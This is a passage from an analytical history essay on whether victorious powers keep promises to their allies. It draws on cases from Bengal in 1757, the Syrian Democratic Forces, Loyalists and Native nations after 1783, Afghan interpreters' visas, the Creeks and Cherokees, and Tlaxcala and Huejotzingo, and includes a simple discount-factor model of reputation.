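In 1757 two cousins, Mahtab Rai and Swarup Chand, ran Bengal's greatest banking house, whose head held the title "Jagat Seth", or banker of the world. They lent to the nawabs, moved much of the province's revenue and profited from the mint at Murshidabad. According to the National Army Museum, they joined the plot because they feared Siraj would seize their wealth. The treaty gave them no payment of their own. They presumably expected to carry on their business under a friendlier nawab.

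Nobody else in Bengal could raise and move money on that scale, and the Company needed the bankers as soon as it had won. At a meeting in their house, they helped to settle how Mir Jafar would pay, with half due at once and the rest over three years. Omichund learned there that his treaty was false. The bankers also had enough money to do real damage by backing another claimant if they were cheated, and the Company left them alone.

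In 1763, as war with the British approached, Mir Qasim seized the Jagat Seth cousins and took them to his fortress at Munger, over the Company's protests, because he expected them to finance his enemies. He had them killed that autumn while the Company's army was driving him out of Bengal. He could no longer defend himself, and he feared the wealth that had made them valuable to the Company. Like the Yamadayev brothers in Chechnya, they fell to another of the victor's allies, but Mir Qasim had already turned against the victor when he killed them.

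The Company bears some responsibility for the deaths because it had put Mir Qasim on the throne. It did not break a promise to the bankers or gain from losing them, but it gradually replaced their house. It had begun minting its own coins at Calcutta under the 1757 settlement, and in 1772 it moved the treasury there from Murshidabad. The heirs' business declined without any single act of betrayal by the Company.

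### The Syrian Democratic Forces

In 2015 the United States encouraged Kurdish and Arab militias in northern Syria to form the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) to fight the jihadist group Islamic State (IS). Washington gave the SDF training and more than $1 billion, according to *After the SDF* (Margolin and Tabler 2026). By March 2019 the SDF had taken the last of IS's territory in Syria.

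The end of the fighting against IS did not by itself decide how the United States treated the SDF. In October 2019 President Trump withdrew troops from a strip along the Turkish border, and Turkey, which regards the SDF's Kurdish core as part of the PKK, attacked. Hundreds died. But other American troops stayed in Syria for six more years. The SDF was guarding thousands of IS prisoners, and Washington had nobody else to do it, because Bashar al-Assad's government in Damascus depended on Russia and Iran. The SDF could also turn to Assad, though he was not a very attractive partner. When Turkey attacked, the SDF let his troops into the border area.

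Rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024. The Americans now had a possible partner in Damascus, and the SDF could no longer turn to Assad as an alternative to them. Because both changes happened at once, it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

In March 2025 Washington brought al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, to sign a framework for merging the SDF into the Syrian state. American troops began to leave in April, according to *US-led coalition*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Lister (2026), in *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria*, recounts how the merger deadline slipped from August to October and then to December while Abdi repeatedly went back for "internal consultation". Lister drew heavily on officials in Damascus and on mediators; the SDF itself said it needed more time to settle the details.

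Fighting broke out in January 2026. On 17 and 18 January the SDF lost about 80% of its territory within 24 hours, as its Arab fighters defected to the government. Lister estimates that Arabs made up 65% to 70% of the force. The SDF pleaded for American intervention. The United States sent diplomats and officers to arrange ceasefires and pressed Abdi to accept a merger, but did not fight for him.

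On 20 January the American envoy, Tom Barrack, publicly made the argument about substitutes, which victors seldom state so openly. He said the SDF's original purpose as the main ground force against IS had "largely expired" (Kurdistan24, *US Signals End of SDF Era, Urges Them to Join Damascus*, 2026). Earlier there had been no Syrian government to work with, he said, but now there was one, which had joined the coalition against IS and was ready to take over the prisons.

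Three days later the Institute for the Study of War's *The Syrian Government Cannot Immediately Replace the SDF as a Counter-ISIS Partner* (2026) warned that only the Kurdish forces were immediately available to hold IS back. The warning had some basis, as Margolin and Tabler write that thousands of detainees escaped or went free during the government's advance. The Americans moved 5,700 others to Iraq, which dealt with the immediate danger and, as Arab Center Washington DC's *The Shrinking Space for Kurdish Autonomy in Syria* argues, weakened the SDF's leverage over Washington. Damascus guarded detainees less well than the SDF, at least that month, but it could offer a unified country and an end to the American deployment. A substitute can do the ally's job less well and still replace it if the victor also wants things that the ally cannot supply.

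The last American troops left on 16 April. In August Abdi dissolved the SDF. Sources told Oweis that prolonged American pressure had made continuing futile (*How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF's dissolution*, 2026). Washington called the merger "genuine integration" (Euronews, *SDF leader now al-Sharaa's adviser as Syria's Kurdish force disbands*, 2026).

Margolin and Tabler collected figures for where the personnel had gone by the end of August.

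| Group | Approximate number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters in four army brigades | 6,000 | Joined, with training done or scheduled |
| Personnel assigned to the Interior Ministry | 4,000 | Reportedly assigned |
| Kurdish internal security police | 10,500 | Expected to serve under the Interior Ministry |
| Women's units | 1,500–2,000 | Heading for the Interior Ministry, though they wanted the army |
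| Fighters from Afrin, in the north-west | 3,000 | Home or returning, reportedly to join the local army division |
| Other fighters | 8,000 | No clear destination |

These add up to roughly 33,000 people. The SDF was usually estimated at 50,000, though it is unclear whether that included the police and the women's units. The leaders did better than many of the fighters. Abdi became a presidential adviser, and one of his commanders became an assistant defence minister. The government first insisted on taking in SDF members one by one but later accepted whole brigades. Arab Center Washington DC notes that observers credit pressure from the US Congress with helping to change the government's position, so the SDF still had some supporters in Washington who could get it better terms.

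It is doubtful that the United States broke a promise. Margolin and Tabler stress that three administrations had described the partnership as temporary and that Abdi has acknowledged this. Tabler used to advise the American envoy for Syria, but the public record supports him on this. Nadia Murad, the Yazidi Nobel laureate who survived IS captivity, said in January, also reasonably, that the people who had fought on the front line were being abandoned. By the definitions used here, the SDF as an organisation was discarded, since it lost its territory, its independence and oil sales worth up to $1 billion a year after the United States declined to defend it.

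The label "mixed" better fits the outcome for Syria's Kurds as a people. In January al-Sharaa made Kurdish a national language and the spring festival of Newroz a public holiday, and he granted citizenship to Kurds who had been stateless since 1962. Assad had offered them much less. Schools then got only limited teaching in Kurdish, which was closer to what the government had wanted. According to the Kurdish news agency ANHA's *Abdi* (2026), Abdi told a forum in Iraqi Kurdistan on 2 December 2026 that work was under way to put Kurdish rights into the constitution. Until that happens, the new rights rest largely on a presidential decree, which a later president could withdraw.

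## Victors who had a reputation to protect

People whom the United States asks for help in a future war can look up what happened to the Syrian Democratic Forces. If what they learn makes them less willing to help, or makes them ask for more in return, a victor has a reason to keep its word even to an ally that is weak, easy to replace and no longer useful. Reputation should therefore matter most to collaborators who have no other protection.

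The example of Maren can show how strong this reason has to be. Suppose the town can no longer revolt, so the invader would gain the full 10 by taxing it. Call this one-time gain g. Other towns help him because they have heard that he keeps his promises, and their trust is worth v to him every year. He cares less about later years than about this one, partly from impatience and partly because he may die or lose his throne. His discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1. A benefit of 1 is worth d to him now if it comes next year, and d² if it comes the year after.

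If he cheats Maren and the other towns never trust him again, he loses dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d) × v. So he does better to keep his promise when

d/(1 − d) × v ≥ g

Suppose v is 1 and g is 10. If d is 0.90, the other towns' future trust is worth 9 to the ruler, and he taxes Maren. If d is 0.95, it is worth 19, and he keeps his promise. The break-even point is about 0.91, so a small change in a ruler's prospects can decide whether he keeps his promise. If the ruler with a d of 0.95 faces an extra 5% chance each year of losing his throne, his d falls to about 0.90 and he breaks the promise.

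The formula assumes that the other towns hear about the broken promise, that they care, and that the invader will want their help again. If only half of them hear, v falls to 0.5 and the patient ruler's 19 falls to 9.5, so he cheats. Towns that do hear may decide that it doesn't affect them. Other merchants in Bengal could have decided this after Clive's false treaty, because Omichund had threatened to expose the plot and they had not. A king who has already taken every town he wants loses nothing if the rest stop trusting him.

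### Loyalists and Native allies after 1783

Britain treated its two groups of allies in the American War of Independence differently. It lost the war, so it was not a victor, but it had offered both groups protection and had to decide what it owed them. One group was the Loyalists, colonists who had sided with the Crown. The other was made up of Native nations, including most of the Six Nations (the Iroquois confederacy) and many peoples of the Ohio country and the Great Lakes.

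British negotiators pressed the Loyalists' case during the peace talks. In a letter of 4 November 1782, printed in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 14*, Richard Oswald reminded the Americans that he had insisted from the beginning on restoring the Loyalists' property or compensating them. The Americans refused. The treaty committed Congress only to recommend that the states return what they had confiscated, and most states ignored the recommendation. In February 1783 the House of Commons censured the peace terms, partly over the Loyalists, and the prime minister, Lord Shelburne, resigned.

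Parliament then decided to pay the Loyalists itself, and in July 1783 it set up a commission to examine their losses. Canadian Genealogy's *Compensation and Honor*, a chapter from a 1915 history, puts the claims at between 4,000 and 5,000 and the total allowed at £3,112,455. Historians usually put the number of awards at about 2,300. Awards ranged from £10 for a common soldier to £44,500 for Sir John Johnson, a New York landowner. The commissioners worked until 1790, questioned each claimant in private and refused to pay for uncultivated land, lost trade or damage done by British troops. Claimants called the process an "inquisition". The government also gave officers half-pay and, before 1787, granted 3.2 million acres in what became Upper Canada.

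The same treaty gave the United States the land south of the Great Lakes as far west as the Mississippi and did not mention the nations living there. Britain had reserved much of that land for them (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Treaty of Paris 1783*). Shelburne denied that he had abandoned them, saying Britain had "remitted" them "to the care of neighbors" (Shepherd 2024, *Thunderstruck*).

The Loyalists could press their case in London. In 1783 the Board of Agents for the American Loyalists published a pamphlet, *Observations on the Fifth Article of the Treaty with America*, calling for a judicial inquiry into their losses, which is roughly what Parliament created. A review of Maya Jasanoff's *Liberty's Exiles* in The New York Review of Books credits hard lobbying for Parliament's commission, and puts the refugees in Britain at about 8,000 white and 5,000 free Black people. Coldham (2022),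 in *The American (Loyalist)*, gives a figure of only 3,000 for Britain and the West Indies together, out of more than 70,000 who left the mainland. Even the smaller group would have included many people who could write to a member of Parliament. According to *Putting a Price on Loyalty* (2018), the Commons was still debating Loyalist petitions in May 1844.

Native leaders had to take their complaints to British officers at Detroit, Niagara and Quebec, who had no say in the treaty. In April 1783 a Wyandot chief at Detroit said he hoped the king's "children" would "be remembered" in any peace. A few days later Frederick Haldimand, the British commander in Canada, opened a copy of the preliminary terms and decided to delay telling the Native leaders. In May the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant told him that the Six Nations had found "that they were forgot". In the same speech, which survives as the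 *1783 Joseph Brant message to Governor Frederick Haldimand of Quebec*, Brant reminded him that Britain had renewed its assurances to defend the Six Nations' lands.

The officers' secrecy suggests that they took reputation seriously. Haldimand had warned London in October 1782 that his troops could not hold Detroit against a determined American attack if the Native nations merely stayed neutral. He needed their trust again soon. The ministers who made the peace were an ocean away and wanted the war over. In the formula, v was large for Haldimand but small for Shelburne, who made the decision.

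A victor's rivals will often publicise its broken promises. The terms could not be kept secret, partly because the Americans had every reason to reveal them. Shepherd describes an American major telling a council on the Ohio that the English "forgot you their children", and an American envoy explaining the boundary to a Delaware chief in June.

### Were the Loyalists paid because they were kin?

The Loyalists were British subjects with deeds and wills to show, but they also shared a language, a religion and often relatives with members of Parliament. Those ties alone could explain why Parliament paid them and forgot the Native nations. Two other groups help to separate the effect of kinship from the effect of having a way to be heard.

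Black Loyalists in London could reach the commission as easily as white ones, but the commissioners rejected most of their property claims. They reasoned that many of these claimants had gained their freedom through the war and so had little to complain of.

The Mohawks had no kin in Parliament, but Brant spoke fluent English, knew powerful families and sailed to London in late 1785. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Thayendanegea* (Brant's Mohawk name), he obtained a pension for himself and about £15,000 for his people's losses. The Loyalists' £3.1 million averages about £44 for each person who fled. The Mohawks' money averages at most £37 a person, since more than 400 of them were living on the Grand River in 1785 and others had settled elsewhere. The gap is smaller than one would expect if kinship had decided everything, although many Loyalists also received offices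 or half-pay.

Brant also asked whether Britain would support the Native nations if the Americans invaded their land. The government politely refused. Paying for past losses cost it little, but promising troops could have led to another war.

In October 1784 Haldimand granted the Mohawks and others of the Six Nations a strip six miles deep on each side of the Grand River, to enjoy "for ever". The Six Nations Elected Council's *The Haldimand Treaty of 1784* gives the original area as 950,000 acres, of which about 48,000 remain. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography puts the grant at about two million acres. The figures differ because the government later decided that it had never bought the northern part and so could not give it away. Officials also disputed the Six Nations' right to sell or lease the land as white Loyalists could.

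Britain's grant to the Six Nations is weak evidence that it was protecting its reputation, because it still wanted them as fighters on the Canadian border, and their usefulness could also explain the grant. A clearer test would involve an audience other than the ally Britain had cheated. The western nations come closer to this, since they had seen what happened to the Six Nations as well as to themselves. British officials gave them supplies, kept the border forts until 1796 and went on saying that the king had not given their land away. But when American troops defeated them at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the nearby British garrison shut its gates against the retreating warriors.

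Many of these nations fought for Britain again in the War of 1812. They had not forgotten the earlier peace or the closed gates, and the Shawnee leader Tecumseh reminded a British general of both in 1813. But the Americans were taking their land, and Britain was the only power that would arm them. Breaking a promise does a victor little harm when the people who remember it have no other ally to turn to. In the peace of 1814, British negotiators spoke up for their Native allies, and the treaty required the United States to restore what the nations had held in 1811. The United States mostly ignored this requirement, and Britain did not force it to comply.

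### How often states keep promises to fight

Political scientists have counted how often governments keep a related promise, to help an allied state in war. Alan Sabrosky's early count, in 1980, found that allies fought alongside their partners only about 27% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell's *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) checked what the treaties required and found that states did what they had promised in 74.5% of cases between 1816 and 1944. Most of the difference arises because Sabrosky's count treats an ally that stayed out of a war as unreliable, even if it had promised only to stay neutral or to help against a different enemy. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) uses a similar figure, about 75%.

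Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, extended the count to 2003 and found that states kept their alliance commitments in war 50% of the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. FFI, Norway's defence research institute, reviewed the recent studies in 2023 and also described the overall rate as low.

All these rates leave out promises that were never tested. An enemy is less likely to attack a country whose allies will obviously defend it, so doubtful alliances are probably overrepresented in the wars on record. Similarly, Nieman and Gibler think democracies look like dependable allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where few of their commitments are tested.

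The rates are even less informative about collaborators. A country usually has to keep a promise to fight while it may still want its ally's help, whereas a conqueror has to reward collaborators after the victory. Allied governments also have a signed agreement, which many militias lacked. But a country can lose thousands of lives by honoring an alliance, while a pension costs very little. It is hard to say whether collaborators should expect better or worse odds, so neither 75% nor 50% is a usable base rate for them.

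The research deals more directly with whether a state that breaks its commitments to one partner loses others. *Previous commitments & future promises* summarises Douglas Gibler's 2008 finding that leaders who had violated earlier agreements should be less likely to form new alliances. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, likewise found that states prefer partners with a record of keeping their commitments. Gibler's result concerns leaders, however. If a bad reputation ends when the leader who earned it leaves office, a successor can break an inherited promise, and the leader after that can start afresh.

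Unreliable states still find allies, and *International reputation and alliance portfolios* tries to explain why. Part of the answer may lie in the treaty terms. Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* finds that a state's reliability affects how prospective allies negotiate, including how precise a treaty they want and how closely they tie the two militaries together.

This weakens the reputation condition. If Maren's neighbours refuse ever to help a king who cheats, v is the whole value of their help. If they only ask for payment in advance, v is just what he loses from the stiffer terms. With d at 0.95 and g at 10, he will cheat if he expects to lose less than about 0.53 a year from those terms.

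### Visas for Afghan interpreters

The United States offered Afghans who worked for its forces a Special Immigrant Visa, which lets the holder and close relatives settle in America. A 2009 law required at least a year of "faithful and valuable" service. Since the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, these Afghans have had no army of their own, no further work to do for the Americans and no rival patron to turn to. Apart from conscience and the efforts of the Afghans' friends in America, Washington has little reason to keep its promise except to protect its reputation.

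Veterans and members of Congress from both parties have argued for years that if the United States abandons its interpreters, nobody will interpret for American soldiers in the next war.

For a long time the government kept the promise on a large scale, though slowly. According to the State Department's *Afghan Special Immigrant Visa (SIV) Quarterly Report* (2026), former employees used 44,522 visa numbers between December 2014 and the end of March 2026, and 5,978 remained. Relatives do not count against the limit on visa numbers.

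The programme has since nearly stopped. The State Department stopped relocation flights from Kabul in January 2025. That November, an Afghan national who had reportedly served in a CIA-backed unit was accused of shooting two National Guard members in Washington, one of whom died. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) describes a cable ordering consular officers to keep scheduled appointments but refuse the visas, and to destroy any already printed. Applications closed on 31 December, and the government suspended visas for all Afghan nationals the next day.

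In February 2026 Congress passed a spending package with no new visas for the programme, although Reason's *Special immigrant visa program needs resuscitation but it's not dead yet* (2026) notes that the government may still issue visas to people who had already applied. A federal court ruled on 6 February that an indefinite halt to processing was illegal, according to AfghanEvac (2026), a group that campaigns for Afghan allies, but the ruling did not lift the ban on entry. From January to March, consular officers interviewed 1,849 people and issued three visas, one to a former employee and two to relatives. AfghanEvac counted no visas issued. Middle East Eye's *US resumes processing Afghan visas that will result in denials* reports its president as saying that applicants were crossing borders for interviews without knowing that officials expected to refuse them.

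The State Department's figures for 31 March 2026 show how many people were still waiting.

| Stage | Former employees | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Application incomplete | 62,043 | not given |
| Waiting for approval of their service | 66,126 | not given |
| Waiting for an interview | 15,522 | 63,374 |
| In final checks | about 318 | 221 |

Many applicants in the first two rows may not qualify. The department decided 2,301 cases at the approval stage that quarter and reported 2,097 refusals or withdrawn approvals. But the 15,522 employees waiting for interviews had passed that stage, and the remaining visas would cover fewer than four in ten of them. Lifting the ban would therefore still leave most of them without a visa unless Congress authorised more. Dyer (2026), in *Hundreds of thousands of Afghans shut out of US resettlement*, cites an August report from AfghanEvac that gives a larger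 total of more than 175,000 Afghans with approvals, which presumably includes relatives at several stages.

Anyone who might work for American forces next has heard how the United States treated those who helped it before, so secrecy does not protect Washington. It is less clear whether they will mind enough to refuse. The SDF accepted American help only four years after the United States had left the Sons of Iraq to al-Maliki's government, because it was fighting Islamic State and needed weapons. People with a dangerous enemy at home or a family to feed may accept a patron with a poor record, as the western nations did in 1812. But nobody has counted those who refused, and a shortage of good interpreters could lead to deaths without appearing in a dataset.

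A bad reputation would also harm soldiers in some future war, who would lack interpreters, rather than the people who decide on the visas. A president who expects to fight no long ground war before leaving office has a v close to zero, and limiting immigration may please his voters now. The government cites security, and the shooting gave it cause to check applicants again. *We both swore the same oath. Afghan allies are still waiting* (Marcellus and Karaghool, 2026) replies that the government should judge each applicant on the evidence rather than refuse a whole nationality. Karaghool worked with American special forces in Iraq, spent three years in an Iraqi prison after they left, and then waited two and a half years for his own visa.

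In November 2026, the visas were still almost entirely stopped. Campaigners had won a smaller concession in September, when the administration agreed to keep a camp in Qatar open for nine more months. More than 1,000 Afghans were living there (Tubman, 2026, *Afghan allies get 9-month reprieve*).

Five years after the fall of Kabul, the outcome is mixed. Tens of thousands of former employees received what the law offered, but thousands more whose service the government had approved received nothing. Even the first group may not be safe. Hundreds of Afghans already living in America fear that the government will revoke their green cards, according to NPR's *They fought for the U.S. in Afghanistan* (2026).

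## Victors who wanted the land, and allies who could petition a court

Arms, usefulness, rivals and reputation all affect what a victor loses by cheating an ally, but what he gains depends on what he wanted from the conquest. An invader who lives on Maren's taxes needs the townspeople to keep farming, and breaking his promise gains him at most the 10 in tax that he agreed to forgo. Suppose instead he has brought settlers who will pay him 40 for the same fields once the townspeople are gone. The town's archers could make a revolt cost him 12, which is enough to deter him from revoking a tax exemption worth 10 but not from seizing land worth 40.

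The usual explanations also leave out whether an ally had its rights in writing and could appeal to someone the local victors did not control. If the invader had an overlord, Maren could send him a copy of its charter and hope he cared more about the charter than about the fields.

### The Creeks who fought beside Andrew Jackson

The Creeks lived in what are now Alabama and Georgia. In 1813 one faction, the Red Sticks, went to war against the United States and the Creeks who supported it. On 27 March 1814 General Andrew Jackson's army and several hundred Cherokee and Creek warriors destroyed the main Red Stick force at Horseshoe Bend.

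A month later General Thomas Pinckney, who commanded the wider campaign, promised the friendly Creeks in writing that when the United States took land to pay for the war, it would respect their claims and reward their leading chiefs with part of that land. In August Jackson called the chiefs to Fort Jackson and demanded about half of the Creeks' land. The Library of Congress' *Andrew Jackson* puts the area at 23 million acres, covering more than half of present-day Alabama and part of southern Georgia. Alabama Heritage's *The Treaty of Ft. Jackson* gives 21,086,793 acres.

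The allies objected that Jackson was punishing them for what the Red Sticks had done. According to the National Park Service's *Treaty of Fort Jackson*, they also pointed out that some of the land belonged to towns that had stayed friendly. According to a history blog (Battlefield Biker's *Result of the Creek War Treaty of 1814*), a warrior named Selocta who had served with Jackson asked him to leave them at least the country west of the Coosa River, and Jackson refused.

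About 36 Creeks signed the treaty because they saw little alternative except more fighting, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Treaty of Fort Jackson*. Reportedly only one was a Red Stick leader, since most Red Sticks were dead or had fled to Florida. So nearly all the people who gave up the land to end the war had been on the winning side.

The treaty, reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *Treaty with the Creeks*, let a chief or warrior who had actively helped the United States keep one square mile around his home if it lay in the ceded territory. His descendants could keep it for as long as they lived there. Bhamwiki's *Treaty of Fort Jackson* puts the number of these reserves at 30, which would total 19,200 acres, less than 0.1% of the land Jackson took. Jackson roughly kept Pinckney's promise to the leading chiefs but broke Pinckney's promise about the towns' claims.

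Jackson had military reasons too. Britain was still at war with the United States, and the new border cut the Creeks off from the British and from Spanish Florida, and secured the road to Mobile. Security alone might have produced much the same line in August 1814, but it does not explain why the United States kept the land after it made peace with Britain that December, ignoring the treaty's clause about restoring Native territory. Alabama's population of settlers and slaves grew from about 9,000 in 1810 to about 128,000 in 1820.

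In the same treaty, the United States guaranteed the Creeks their remaining land. In 1825 William McIntosh, who had led Creek warriors for Jackson, and a handful of other chiefs sold most of the Georgia part, and the Creek council had McIntosh killed for it. President John Quincy Adams set that sale aside, but the Creeks gave up nearly all the same land in the treaty that replaced it. The army deported most of the remaining Creeks in 1836 and 1837. More than 700 Creek men were then fighting for the United States against the Seminoles in Florida. Officers had promised to protect their families in Alabama, but local militiamen attacked the families' camps.

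The Creeks had done better when their neighbours wanted something other than land. For much of the eighteenth century, colonists traded with them mainly for deerskins, which they could get only if Creek hunters stayed on Creek land. By 1814 deer were scarce and planters wanted the land for cotton. Because the Creeks' trade lost its value just as their land was gaining it, we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more.

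### The Cherokees after Horseshoe Bend

At Horseshoe Bend, Cherokee warriors swam the river behind the Red Sticks' camp, took the camp's canoes and attacked from the rear while most of Jackson's men still faced a log wall at the front. The land Jackson took a few months later included some the Cherokees claimed. They sent a delegation to Washington, and in March 1816 the federal government returned about 4 million acres to them, over Jackson's objections. Six months later Jackson, as a treaty commissioner, persuaded Cherokee chiefs to sell most of it.

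Georgia wanted the rest of the Cherokees' land. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 to buy out the Native nations there, and in 1829 prospectors found gold on Cherokee land. Jackson became president the same year, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. In December 1835 a small group that included Major Ridge, who had fought at Horseshoe Bend, signed the Treaty of New Echota without the Cherokee government's authority. The treaty gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 Cherokees and forced them west. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 died.

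Five years after Horseshoe Bend the Cherokees' outcome was mixed, but within twenty-five years the United States had discarded them. The Choctaws and Chickasaws, who had also taken the American side in the Creek War, had to leave in the 1830s too, as did the surviving Red Sticks. In the long run it made little difference to any of these peoples whether they had helped the United States or fought it.

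### Allies of victors who wanted tribute

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico under Hernán Cortés were few and lived on what the local population produced. The Crown gave many of them an encomienda, the right to a town's tribute and labour, so emptying the towns would have ruined the holders.

Huejotzingo, a city-state south-east of Mexico City, helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs in 1521. Almost forty years later its people still lived on their land under their own governor, council and nobles. This was not a reward for their help, because the defeated Aztecs of the capital also kept their own governor and council. Here too the victor's aim decided what happened to allies and enemies alike, and in this case both stayed in place.

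Britain's African allies make a closer comparison because the victor was the same. In Buganda, British officials wanted taxes and later cotton, and they gave the leading chiefs land. In neighbouring Kenya, the Maasai had fought alongside British-led troops since the 1890s, but officials there wanted the Rift Valley for European farmers. In 1904 they moved the Maasai to two reserves, promising that the arrangement would last as long as the Maasai people existed. By 1913 they had moved the northern group again to free its land for settlers. The comparison is imperfect because Buganda, unlike the Maasai, also had a government that Britain could use, and officials tended to think that herders wasted good land.

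Victors rarely agree on what they want, and a victor who wants tribute may come to want land once too few people are left to pay it. Some Spaniards in Mexico wanted land for cattle, and in 1531 others founded the town of Puebla between several Native provinces. Meanwhile, epidemics were killing the people who paid tribute. In *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, a lecture on the province of Tlaxcala, the historian Charles Gibson described the late sixteenth century as a time of more masters and fewer workers. Grants of Tlaxcalan land to Spaniards multiplied despite royal orders against them.

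### Tlaxcala and Huejotzingo before the king

Settlers and officials in Mexico answered to a king in Spain who had interests of his own, so an ally with a grievance could petition him. Tlaxcala and Huejotzingo are a good test of whether this mattered, because they were neighbours and both joined Cortés before he took the Aztec capital. Gibson thought Tlaxcala differed from the other allies in the number of soldiers it sent, not in the kind of help it gave.

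Tlaxcala sent nobles to Spain several times. Herrera Valdez (2015), in *Origen y significado del escudo de Tlaxcala*, traces the embassy of 1534 to alarm over the founding of Puebla less than 35 kilometres away. That embassy won two written grants. One made Tlaxcala a "loyal" city with a coat of arms, and the other barred the king and his successors from ever giving the province to a private lord. In 1562, four nobles took a letter to Philip II asking him to confirm his father's grants (Díaz Serrano, 2012, *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España*). They also asked for exemption from tribute and for several more towns, which they said Cortés had promised them by word of mouth. In 1563 Philip confirmed the province's government and boundaries and granted eight coats of arms, but he limited the tax exemption to the families who received the arms. In 1585 he exempted the whole population.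 Officials seem never to have respected this exemption, and Gibson found that Tlaxcalans had paid tribute year after year since 1521.

Huejotzingo went to court early and won. While Cortés was away in 1529 and 1530, the officials governing Mexico took heavy taxes from the town, which was then part of his estates. Cortés sued them when he returned, and Huejotzingo joined the suit and submitted painted records of what it had paid. In 1538 the king ordered the return of two-thirds of the tribute, according to World History Commons.

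The town's next appeal failed. In 1560 its council wrote to Philip in Nahuatl, the local language, asking him to relieve the town of a new tribute of 14,800 pesos a year, plus maize. The town had previously paid 2,050 pesos, which a royal judge had set after he saw that the people could not find the gold the Spaniards were demanding. The Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* lists what the townspeople had done for Cortés, including supplying wood and pitch for the boats he used against the Aztec capital and marching with his men as far as Guatemala.

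The councillors could cite no written grant that limited their tribute, although the Crown seems to have given the town a coat of arms in 1553. Cortés had told them many times that he would speak for them at court. "But perhaps before you he forgot us," they wrote, thirteen years after his death. They added that they could not come in person because they had no money for the voyage.

Their letter is a plea, and some of its claims are doubtful. They claimed their ancestors had paid tribute to nobody, although the Aztecs had dominated the town in the fifteenth century. They also claimed that the Spaniards had hanged several Tlaxcalan nobles for fighting badly. The Tlaxcalans were selective too, and apparently never told Philip that they had fought Cortés before joining him. The rise in tribute may not have been aimed at Huejotzingo in particular. A Spanish official took a census of the province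 in 1560, according to *Some Demographic Considerations of the Matrícula de Huexotzinco* (2015), and the Crown was moving from fixed sums for whole communities to a charge per head.

Tlaxcala still paid less than Huejotzingo, though it had far more people. In 1567 its council was defending a tribute of 8,000 fanegas of maize a year (a fanega is about a bushel and a half). Even at a peso a fanega, a high price for the time, that was little more than half of what Huejotzingo owed in money alone. By the end of the century Tlaxcala's tribute had also risen, and its officials went to prison because they couldn't pay it.

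The written grants probably helped Tlaxcala, but comparing it with Huejotzingo cannot prove this, because Tlaxcala had also sent more soldiers and could afford to keep sending nobles to Spain. Huejotzingo's two appeals are easier to compare with each other. In 1538 the town's opponents were officials whom the king had already replaced, and Cortés was a fellow plaintiff. In 1560 it was asking a king who had recently defaulted on his debts to give up his own revenue.

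Tlaxcala fits the same explanation. Philip readily gave it coats of arms, which cost him nothing, and boundaries, which came at the settlers' expense. But he took more than twenty years to exempt its people from tribute, and his officials kept collecting it afterward. An appeal to a distant ruler seems to work best when someone other than the ruler bears the loss.

### Worcester v. Georgia

The Cherokees had stronger documents than Tlaxcala and a more independent court. The US Senate had approved their treaties, and the Supreme Court had nothing to gain from their land.

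In the late 1820s Georgia passed laws that extended its authority over Cherokee territory and abolished the Cherokee government there. The Cherokee Nation asked the Supreme Court to stop the state. In the 1831 opinion reproduced in Digital History's *Cherokee Nation v. the State of Georgia*, Chief Justice John Marshall acknowledged the nation's complaint that Georgia meant to seize land assured to it by treaties still in force. But the Court ruled that it could not hear the case because the Cherokees were not a foreign state.

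Georgia then gave the Cherokee Nation a better case by requiring white people living in Cherokee territory to obtain a licence and swear loyalty to the state. Samuel Worcester, a missionary, and several others refused, and a Georgia court sentenced them to four years of hard labour. Worcester and another missionary appealed with lawyers hired by the Cherokee Nation, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*. In March 1832 the Court struck down Georgia's laws. Marshall wrote that the Cherokee nation occupied its own territory, "in which the laws of Georgia can have no force".

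The New Georgia Encyclopedia says Cherokee leaders hoped the decision would persuade the federal government to step in. Jackson wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born". The Court had told Georgia to release the missionaries but had not ordered the president to do anything, so strictly speaking he was not defying it. Georgia ignored the Court and began giving away Cherokee land by lottery that year.

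Late in 1832 South Carolina threatened to disregard a federal tariff, and Jackson's circle did not want a quarrel with Georgia at the same time. Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia* describes the compromise that followed, in which Georgia repealed the licence law and the missionaries accepted pardons. The missionaries, whose imprisonment had brought the case before the Court, went free, and Georgia kept its claim to the land even though the Cherokees had won the legal argument.

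The Maasai did worse in court. They sued over their second removal in 1913, and the judges dismissed the case, ruling that an agreement between the Crown and the Maasai was a treaty, which a colonial court could not enforce.

Written rights had more effect much later. Marshall's opinion became a foundation of the American law of tribal sovereignty. In 1962 a federal commission authorised nearly $4 million for almost nine million acres that Jackson had taken at Fort Jackson. That was about 44 cents an acre, although the government was already charging at least $2 an acre for public land in 1814. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in McGirt v. Oklahoma that the reservation the Creeks received in the West still existed for the purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. No Creek who fought at Horseshoe Bend lived to benefit, and the treaties did little within five or fifty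 years for the allies who signed them.

### Are land and law separate causes?

The victor's aim partly determines which allies are useful, since a tax collector is useful only to a victor who wants taxes. But the Creek case suggests that aim and usefulness are separate factors. The United States needed Creek soldiers in 1836, more than twenty years after Horseshoe Bend, yet it deported their families while the men were serving because it valued Creek land more than their service.

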